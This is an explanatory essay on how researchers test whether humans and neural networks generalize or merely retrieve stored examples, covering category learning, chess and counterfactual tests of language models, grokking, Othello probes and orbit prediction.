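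Research on how people learn categories ran into this problem. In the 1960s Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* describes a later version of the procedure. The experimenter places nine dots at random to make a *prototype*, then creates the category's members by randomly shifting each dot a little. People study the shifted patterns but not the prototype. When Posner and Keele showed participants the prototype, they responded to it more strongly than to any pattern they had studied. They seemed to have averaged the examples and stored the result.

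In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer published a model that produces results of this kind without summarizing the examples. It stores every example and compares each new item with all of them. To find the similarity of two items, it starts from 1 and multiplies by a number below 1 for each feature on which they differ. The probability of putting an item in category A is its total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to all the stored examples.

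Suppose items have four features, each either 1 or 0, and each difference between two items multiplies their similarity by 0.2. Category A has the stored members 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and category B has 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The prototype of A, 1111, is not stored. It differs from each member of A in one feature, for a total similarity of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and from each member of B in three, for a total of 4 × 0.008 = 0.032. The model puts it in A with probability 0.8 / 0.832, or 96%. The stored item 0111 has a total similarity of 1.12 to category A, including 1 for matching itself, and about 0.12 to category B. The model puts it in A with probability 90%, which is lower than for the prototype, even though the prototype was never stored.

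Douglas Hintzman later did the same for Posner and Keele's result. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* explains that the prototype matches nothing in Hintzman's model exactly but matches everything closely, and the matches add up to a strong response.

None of this shows that people store only examples. *Categorization* explains that comparing items with stored examples and comparing them with a prototype, a single stored average, predict different responses near the centre of a category. An item can be arbitrarily close to a prototype, but it can't be close to all of a set of scattered examples at once. As items approach the centre, responses should therefore keep rising if people use a prototype and level off if they use examples. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, researchers fitted both kinds of model to the choices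 of 71 people. A prototype model fitted best for 58% of them and an example-based model for 20%, although the training had asked people to remember particular pairings of animals and scenes. For nearly all the rest, neither model fitted better than chance.

Anyone who tests a machine on new cases can also run a *nearest-neighbour baseline* on them. This program stores the training examples, finds the one most similar to each new case and returns that example's answer. If it does as well as the machine, the test doesn't show whether the machine uses an internal model or a store of examples.

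Whether the baseline does as well depends a great deal on the question. Suppose the stored sums include 37 + 47 = 84 but not 37 + 48. Asked for 37 + 48, the baseline wrongly returns 84, the answer to the most similar stored problem. Asked whether 37 + 48 is more than 100, it correctly returns "no", and it will be right about nearly every other pair too. A tester who wants to detect addition should therefore ask for the exact sum. The tester also has to define "most similar", because a baseline that treats two problems as similar when their totals are close already has addition built in.

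### Chess positions from familiar to scrambled

A tester can create any number of new chess positions without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker asked language models for the best move in 1,500 positions (*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, first posted in January 2026 and later extended). They could not inspect the training data, so they estimated how much relevant material it held.

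One group of 500 consisted of opening positions that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For another, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and kept the resulting positions that were not in the database. For the last, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which gives legal positions that look like no real game. A chess engine then measured how much each move worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn, capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000.

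| Model | Openings | After random moves | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |

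The table gives the average loss per move, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The GPT figures come from moves in coordinate notation (e2e4) and the others from standard chess notation. The choice of notation made little difference to the results.

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues give the most weight to the illegal moves. A weaker move in a strange position may only mean that the position is hard, but the rules for legal moves are the same in every position. Someone who knows the rules should slow down on a strange board but still make legal moves. The researchers conclude that the models rely on patterns from familiar positions.

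This seems right for the models that answered with little or no reasoning, but the scrambled boards differ from the openings in more than familiarity. The player to move is in check in 54% of the scrambled boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check has far fewer legal moves. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on scrambled boards came in these positions. When the researchers excluded the positions with check, illegal moves were still more common on scrambled boards than in the openings, but by a smaller margin.

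The results for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning fit the conclusion less well. It made no illegal moves after random play. On scrambled boards it made them in 22% of the positions with a check and in about 1% of those without. A model that moves legally in 99% of the positions without a check, on boards unlike any game, has learned how the pieces move, even if it often fails to respond to a check. It also wrote more before answering when the position was less familiar: about 3,400 tokens for an opening, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 for a scrambled board. Logan's subjects likewise took longer when they could no longer rely on memory.

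Pleiss and colleagues interpret the effect of the extra tokens differently. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized, because each additional 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 23% in openings but by only 4% on scrambled boards. They also note that the ratio of the loss on scrambled boards to the loss in openings rose from 16 to 25. But the ratio rose only because play improved even faster in openings, and the difference between the two losses shrank by more than half.

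The scrambled boards may be harder for any player. Lc0, a chess program that learned by playing itself, lost an average of 4 to 54 hundredths of a pawn depending on the group of positions. Claude's score is also less reliable because 40% of its answers on scrambled boards hit a length limit. Without those answers, its share of illegal moves falls from 72% to 54%. The study compared the models with random play and with Lc0, but not with a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the move from the most similar known position. That comparison would have been most useful for the positions after random moves, where it would have shown how well copying works.

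### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A tester can also leave the question looking familiar but change the rule, so that the remembered answer is wrong. Base 9 has no digit 9, so one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 57 and 28 in base 9, one starts with 7 + 8, which is fifteen, or one nine and six left over, so one writes 6 and carries 1. The next column is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, which makes the sum 86. A system that repeats what it learned from ordinary arithmetic will give 85.

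In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried this with eleven tasks, including addition in unusual bases, a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently worse than under the usual ones. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the change.

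With this method, even wrong answers are informative. An answer of 85 suggests interference from ordinary arithmetic, while 76 suggests a forgotten carry. The tester has to choose sums whose answers differ between the two bases, which rules out 23 + 14 because it is 37 in both.

Even so, an answer of 85 does not prove that a system cannot add in base 9. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "blue" is printed in red, even though they know their colours. Logan explains this by supposing that attending to something is enough to make people recall whatever they associate with it, whether they want to or not. A system could similarly know the new rule and still tend to give the old answer.

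Wu and colleagues tested models that predate those trained to write out long reasoning, which can work through the columns one at a time. GPT-5's legal play after random moves suggests that such reasoning can close much of the gap. Base 9 is now a poor test, because the study and discussions of it have been public since 2023. A newly invented rule would be better, but the prompt has to state it, because inferring a rule from examples is a different ability.

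### Problems that were open when training ended

A model that solves a problem still open when its training ended cannot have stored the complete answer, but it may well have stored the method. The 2026 search for unusual elliptic curves shows how much this distinction matters.

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. Its *rank* is the number of independent families of solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

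In August 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31. They found both within days using the company's model Claude, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Their prompt asked for a curve of rank at least 30 and 30 independent points on it, which prove the rank. Nobody knew of such a curve before, so Claude cannot have copied it.

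But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that all the new record curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, in which a particular surface is sliced in the right way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI "a real participant in the search", but stressed that a human had constructed the geometric object behind it two decades earlier. By November the searchers had gone through roughly 10<sup>19</sup> curves and found three of rank at least 32.

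Using a known method to get an unknown answer is still generalization, as when a child who has been taught to carry does so correctly in a new sum. The curves therefore count against the view that the model only returns stored answers, but they provide little evidence about whether it can invent a method. Measuring what the model added would also require a baseline, such as the records that Elkies's technique would have reached with the same computing power and no language model.

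Some of the work went beyond running the old search. For decades Elkies's surface was the only one that yielded curves of high rank, but starting in August Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the AI search, found several others. If AI found those surfaces, they are better evidence of an internal model than the records are. Nobody seems to have a way of reaching arbitrarily high ranks. Lewis Combes of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta Magazine that there was no hint of one from people or computers. This is only one problem, and one that suits sheer searching, so it does not show what AI can do elsewhere in mathematics.

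Timing can also make it hard to tell where a method came from. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes a case in which the mathematician Stadlmann published a proof about gaps between prime numbers, and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. The systems may have started from the new proof or reached their results without it. Researchers could find out by rerunning the systems without access to the proof, provided it had not since entered their training data.

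### Models whose training data stops at a past date

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Testers could check the model's answer against Einstein's theory, which the model could not have read.

Developers have already built smaller models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913, and compares it with others such as Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and a cutoff of 1930. One way to check a cutoff is to measure how many bits a model needs to reconstruct each byte (roughly one letter) of text. TypewriterLM needs 1.24 bits for text from before 1913 and 1.60 for later text, an increase of 30%. The increase is 41% for Talkie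 and 42% for Llama 3.1, an ordinary model with a cutoff in 2023.

One would expect an increase if the later text stayed out of training. But an increase cannot rule out small leaks, such as a modern preface in a scan of an old book, because a few pages would hardly change the average. A few pages on general relativity would be enough to invalidate Hassabis's test.

Current date-limited models are also weak. *Chronologic* (2026) is a benchmark of how well models represent the past. When it scores models by the probabilities they give to possible answers, the base version of Talkie comes first in every category, because modern models tend to give modern wording higher probabilities. The other scores are mixed, but modern models do far better on knowledge questions, where the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions scores 23, against 94 for Kimi K3 and 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a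 model does poorly on questions about its own period, we would learn very little from its failure to derive general relativity. Training a stronger model is difficult because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on.

Deriving general relativity would be impressive for a model with a 1911 training cutoff, but the result would need careful interpretation. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Combining these would be remarkable, as it was when Einstein did it, but the ideas would already have been in the model's training data. The wording of the prompt also matters, since asking the model to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time reveals most of the answer. Almost every physicist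 alive in 1911 would have failed this test. A series of smaller discoveries made after the cutoff would be more informative, because a model could succeed at some and fail at others.

### Leaked questions and misread failures

A test on new cases needs new questions, but published questions often aren't new. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, they found pages containing much of the question's wording and the correct answer.

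They also rewrote 100 other questions to describe the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This is weak evidence that the models had memorized the original wording, because an indirect description makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. With 100 questions, chance can also easily move one model's score by five points. GPT-4o's score rose by nine points when the questions were merely paraphrased. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% it would get by guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in the testing.

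Questions written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into its training data, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Logan dealt with this problem by having each of two groups practise the letters that the other did not. Researchers who train their own models can do the same by training one model on the first half of a set of problems and another on the second half. With a finished commercial model, the best they can do is compare the difficulty of the old and new questions by testing them on people or programs that have seen neither.

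A system that fails on cases that are really new and no harder than the old ones may not have been retrieving. It may have misread the question. Pleiss and colleagues gave the models each position as a line of letters and digits, and they acknowledge that an unusual line may break into unfamiliar tokens. A system may also run out of room for its answer, as Claude did, or may have learned something it has no reason to use in the test, like rats that learn a maze but show it only once there is food at the end. Testers can check for these causes by presenting the same case in another form, allowing a longer answer, or asking about the rule directly. If the system then succeeds, it had already learned the rule.

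A system can also fail because it computes with the wrong rule. The two-weight network that practised only 2 + 3 got that sum right and 100 + 1 wrong. It computed both answers by multiplying and adding, and it contains no list of answers. One can see this only by looking at the weights, because someone who saw just the two answers might conclude that the network had memorized the first.

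## Looking inside a network for a model of its inputs

A network's answers, like those of Block's lookup machine, do not show how it produces them. Millière and Buckner consider this a strong reason to study how language models work inside.

A network is much easier to inspect than a brain, because researchers can record every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. But these numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. We could not tell whether a network is adding or looking up the answer just from a complete list of the multiplications that turn 57 + 68 into 125. The clearest results therefore come from networks small enough to analyze completely.

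### Addition around a circle

*Modular addition* wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the blanks in tables of operations like this one. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

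One network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps, it was almost perfect on the half it had never seen. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It memorized these early on and generalized to the rest after about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. The researchers found that the network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations.

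An ordinary clock is enough to show the method. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.866 and 0.5. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

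sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which it can calculate from the same coordinates. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

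On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. Each number lies 14 positions beyond the previous one on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions beyond it on the others. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. If the circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbours about −2.

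Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these circles by removing parts of it. When they kept only the components of the output that belong to the five circles, the error fell by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than guessing.

They also tested versions of the network from different points in training, both with only the circles and without them. The network spent the first 1,400 epochs memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually came to use the circles, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. It started getting new sums right only after that, as the memorized answers faded. A test on new sums at epoch 9,000 would have suggested that the network had only memorized, even though most of the mechanism for adding was already in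 place.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours the circles because they need smaller weights than the memorized answers. Their networks never generalized without weight decay or a similar pressure, but Power and colleagues' division network generalized without weight decay after much longer training.

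Other networks learn variations on this method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) explains that some learn a different algorithm for the same task, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock", and that a single network can contain several algorithms at once. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

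Networks that multiply modulo a prime number also use circles, but researchers who first looked for them found a jumble of every possible frequency because they had put the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network treats each number as a power of one fixed number and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3<sup>0</sup>. So 2 × 6 becomes 3<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 3<sup>5</sup> = 5, which is right because 12 − 7 = 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed the circles. When researchers fail to find a simple mechanism in a network, they may therefore only have looked for it in the wrong terms.

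### A race between memorizing and generalizing

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes grokking as a competition between a part of the network that memorizes and a part that generalizes. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, turned this idea into a prediction by timing the two processes separately. They measured how many epochs a network needs to get 99% of unseen modular divisions right, and how many it needs to memorize the same amount of data with random answers, which have no rule to find. If memorizing is faster, the network should memorize first and generalize later.

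They also found that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, well below the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found for their language models. For division modulo 113, half of the table contains 6,328 examples. At about 6.85 bits per answer, memorizing them all takes about 43,300 bits, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters.

Some networks well above that size generalized with no delay instead of memorizing first. Larger networks memorized and generalized faster, but the time needed for memorizing fell more steeply. Grokking began near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing. Across ten prime numbers, Song and Ye found a rank correlation of 0.988 between the predicted and actual sizes, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

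Their formulas also implied that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. They found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction is rough, and the researchers had to recalibrate it for each training setup. But the results show that a network with enough room to memorize its training data may still learn the rule first.

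### Decoding a board position and then changing it

Nobody can analyze a large network as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues analyzed their small one. For larger networks, researchers usually start by guessing at a quantity the network might represent, then try to decode it from the activations. If they can, they edit the activations to change that quantity and check whether the output changes to match.

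The best-known example is a network that plays Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on each square, but which moves are legal depends on those colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the rules or a board. In new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% before training. To check whether it had memorized games, they trained another network without any of the games that start with a disc on C5, which make up a quarter of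 the possible games. Its predictions were still legal 99.98% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained *probes* to look for a board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares.

This result does not yet show that the network uses a board. Probes of the same kind identified 74% of squares correctly even when the network had random weights, because the moves leave traces in the activations even if the network doesn't use them. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. A powerful probe might also compute the board itself rather than read it from the network, since the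 list of moves and the rules are enough to reconstruct it.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then checked which moves the network predicted. They had to repeat the change in successive layers, because later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the original board. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

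Changing the network's internal representation of the board made its predictions largely match the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give the figures for 1,000 test positions. Measured against those legal moves, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have memorized the right moves for them.

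Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex probes because simple ones, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that simple probes work very well when they test whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. This change raised accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. As with multiplication, the structure was simple, but researchers had described it in terms that did not match the network's representation.

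Late in the game, the network seems to use both its internal board and a shortcut to predict legal moves. It often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the complete board appears. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, which may make a shortcut possible. But changing the internal board in these positions still changed the network's predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

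Researchers have applied the same two steps to much larger models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened this pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in every conversation and named it as the food with the most calories at McDonald's. The pattern clearly affects the output, but a concept of one bridge is much less than a model of how bridges behave. Beckmann and Queloz also note that researchers still disagree about whether the technique for finding such patterns reliably identifies what the model uses.

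### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a much more negative conclusion about a network that predicts the orbits of planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new ones were extremely accurate. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its sun:

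*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that used this law to predict orbits should need only a little extra training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained the network on examples of forces, but it predicted other forces poorly. They then took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not include distance.

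Such a search returns its best formula even when the fit is bad, so the network probably doesn't calculate cosines of cosines. But its predictions did not follow Newton's law. The data doesn't explain this failure, because a simple nearest-neighbour program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities learned from the same examples, and the search recovered the correct law from that program's predictions in all five samples.

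Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at about ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law appeared many times in the models' training data. However, the prompt didn't identify the values to predict as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

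The researchers call their general method an *inductive bias probe*. It measures how a network tends to generalize from little data. For Othello, they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained the network further on 100 examples, and examined its predictions for other move sequences. They repeated this 100 times with different labels. If the network represents move sequences by the board positions they produce, it should give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same position, and often give different predictions for sequences that lead to different positions.

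On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Part of the gap seems to arise because the trained network was worse at separating boards that allow the same legal moves. Its original training rewarded only predicting moves, which did little to encourage distinguishing such boards.

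This result is compatible with the evidence from changing the board, because the two experiments measure different things. Li and colleagues showed that the network uses a board to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues showed that it does not readily use the same board for a new task after a handful of examples. Other results from Vafa and colleagues are more favourable. When transformers learned to identify which player had more discs, the one with Othello training reached 95.6% accuracy and the one without it reached 75.4%. Predicting moves had evidently taught the network something about the board that was useful for other purposes.

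In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the work on orbits and traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring intervals are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distances accurately can't calculate a force that depends on them.

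Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, simple probes could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true.

There is a good reason for this. With 100 points, a network can fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century, and continue the curve. With two, it has to work out how gravity bends the path. If Δ*t* is the time between positions, the next position is approximately

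next = 2 × current − previous + (Δ*t*)<sup>2</sup> × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last corrects for the sun's pull. In these simulations that pull depended only on the planet's position, so predicting the next point accurately amounts to calculating the force.

The network with 100 positions made the more accurate long-range predictions, so accurate prediction did not require Newton's method. The network had a good internal model of orbits, but that model is little help with questions about force. A claim that a network has an internal model must therefore specify what the model represents and which questions it can be used to answer.

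The reply is weaker than the Othello evidence in one respect. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues decoded the force but did not alter it to see whether the predicted orbit would change. They also did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether the network could apply what it had learned to a new task.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how general-purpose language models do ordinary arithmetic. They traced most of this ability to a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a narrow pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range. The neuron then raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. For 57 + 68, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 120 and 130, and another might raise the scores of answers that end in 5. Together they pick out 125, which neither could do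 alone.

The researchers concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than on memorized sums or a general procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite this study and a 2024 analysis that found something similar in the Othello network in support of their own.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found instead that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size. The models add these numbers in much the same way as the small network that learned to add modulo 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed this by changing the models' activations.

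The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. A rule about a number's last digit is also a rule about its position on a circle with ten points, and a rule about the range a number falls in gives its approximate position along a line. Testing with longer numbers would help to tell the two accounts apart, because a collection of narrow rules, like the interpolating table of sums, is reliable only within the range it covers.

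### Whether deep networks can only retrieve

Some researchers argue that all deep networks retrieve, whatever one finds inside them. The most general version of this argument comes from Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A *kernel machine* stores its training examples and bases each answer on how similar the new input is to each of them, much like Medin and Schaffer's model of how people learn categories. Domingos proved that one can write the output of a network trained by gradient descent in a similar form:

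*y*(*x*) ≈ *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *y*(*x*) is the trained network's output for the input *x*, and *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is its output before training. The sum runs over all the training examples *x*<sub>*i*</sub>. The coefficient *a*<sub>*i*</sub> reflects how far off the network was on that example during training, and *K* is the similarity between the two inputs:

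*K*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = ∫ ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*y*(*x*) · ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*y*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) d*t*

The expression ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*y*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change if each weight moved slightly. Two inputs are similar if the same small changes in the weights affect both outputs in the same way. The integral adds up this similarity over all of training. The result holds because each step of gradient descent also shifts the output for *x*, and the shift is larger the more similar *x* is to the training examples. The formula is exact if the steps are infinitely small and approximate otherwise.

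For example, in the network with two weights, which outputs *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b*, the similarity of two sums is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and the network trains on 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 0 = 1 until it gets both right. Each example then has a coefficient of 1/6.

For 100 + 1, the untrained network gives 50.5. The similarity of 100 + 1 to 2 + 3 is 100 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 203, and its similarity to 1 + 0 is 100. Domingos's formula gives 50.5 + 203/6 + 100/6 = 101, which is correct. Training has brought both weights to 1, so the network can add any two numbers. It is both a similarity-weighted sum over two examples and a rule for addition. Showing that a network fits the formula therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a rule.

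The formula also doesn't imply that the network stores its training examples. If this network trained on a million sums, the formula would have a million terms, but the network would still have only two weights.

In this small network the measure of similarity, *K*, is fixed, but in a deep network it changes with the weights, so the network learns it. The measure may include the rule, as it does in the nearest-neighbour baseline that compares sums by their totals. So even if a network's answers can be described as comparisons with past examples, it may still have learned the rule as part of *K*.

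In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet instead describes a trained network as a large curve fitted to data. Because its weights stay fixed during use, he considers it a static database that one can only retrieve things from. This database holds small programs as well as facts, and can blend neighbouring entries. If someone asks for an explanation of how to sort a list in Python in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves the facts about sorting and a program for changing the style.

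But a fixed system can still compute. A pocket calculator's circuits never change, yet it correctly adds numbers that nobody has entered before. A network that retrieves a program and then runs it does more than return a stored item, as does Levesque's imagined person when adding with the help of the pamphlet.

Chollet also argues that networks learn such programs badly because networks consist of smooth functions, which suit recognizing patterns but not exact steps such as carrying a digit. According to Chollet, a transformer trained on a great many sums will therefore get almost all sums right, but never all of them. The network that learned to add modulo 113 is a partial counterexample, because it uses smooth waves to compute an exact rule with an abrupt jump from 112 back to 0. But it only handles 113 numbers, so it does not show that a network can learn to carry digits in sums of any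 length.

Chollet's further claim, that a model is helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data, is harder to defend. GPT-5 made legal moves on nearly all of the scrambled chessboards where the king was not in check, even though those boards did not resemble real games.

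## Finding which component learns by freezing and resetting

The question of where a system learns can mean which process makes the change, which component holds it, or when the system computes the generalization that lets it handle new cases. In an ordinary trained network, gradient descent makes the change, the weights hold it, and most of the generalizing happens during training. For other systems, each question has to be answered separately.

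| System | Process that makes the change | Component that holds it | When the generalization is computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Copying examples into a store | The store | When a question arrives |
| Ordinary trained network | Gradient descent | The weights | Mostly during training |
| Language model given examples | A user adds examples and the network reads them | The context, activations and cache | While the network reads the prompt, using weights set earlier |
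| Agent that keeps notes | The model writes a note and its software saves it | The external memory | Partly when the model writes the note, partly when it reads it |

For language models and agents, people often disagree about how much of the generalizing had already happened in pretraining.

### Learning by storing examples

Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier sorts fruit by weight. It trains by saving two examples, a lemon of 100 grams and a melon of 1,500 grams. Given a fruit of 1,200 grams, it calculates that the weight is 1,100 grams from the lemon's and 300 from the melon's, and answers "melon". This is *lazy learning*, because the program generalizes only when it receives a question. An *eager* learner generalizes during training. Here it could calculate the midpoint, 800 grams, save it as the boundary between lemons and melons, and discard the examples.

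The two programs classify every fruit the same way, because anything above 800 grams is closer in weight to the melon. But if someone deletes the examples after training, the eager program still works, while the lazy one has nothing to compare new fruit with. The lazy program is easier to update because it can learn about a 300-gram grapefruit by adding one line to its list, while the eager program must replace its cutoff with two new ones, at 200 and 900 grams. But the lazy program does more work when it classifies fruit, since a simple version compares each new fruit with every stored one.

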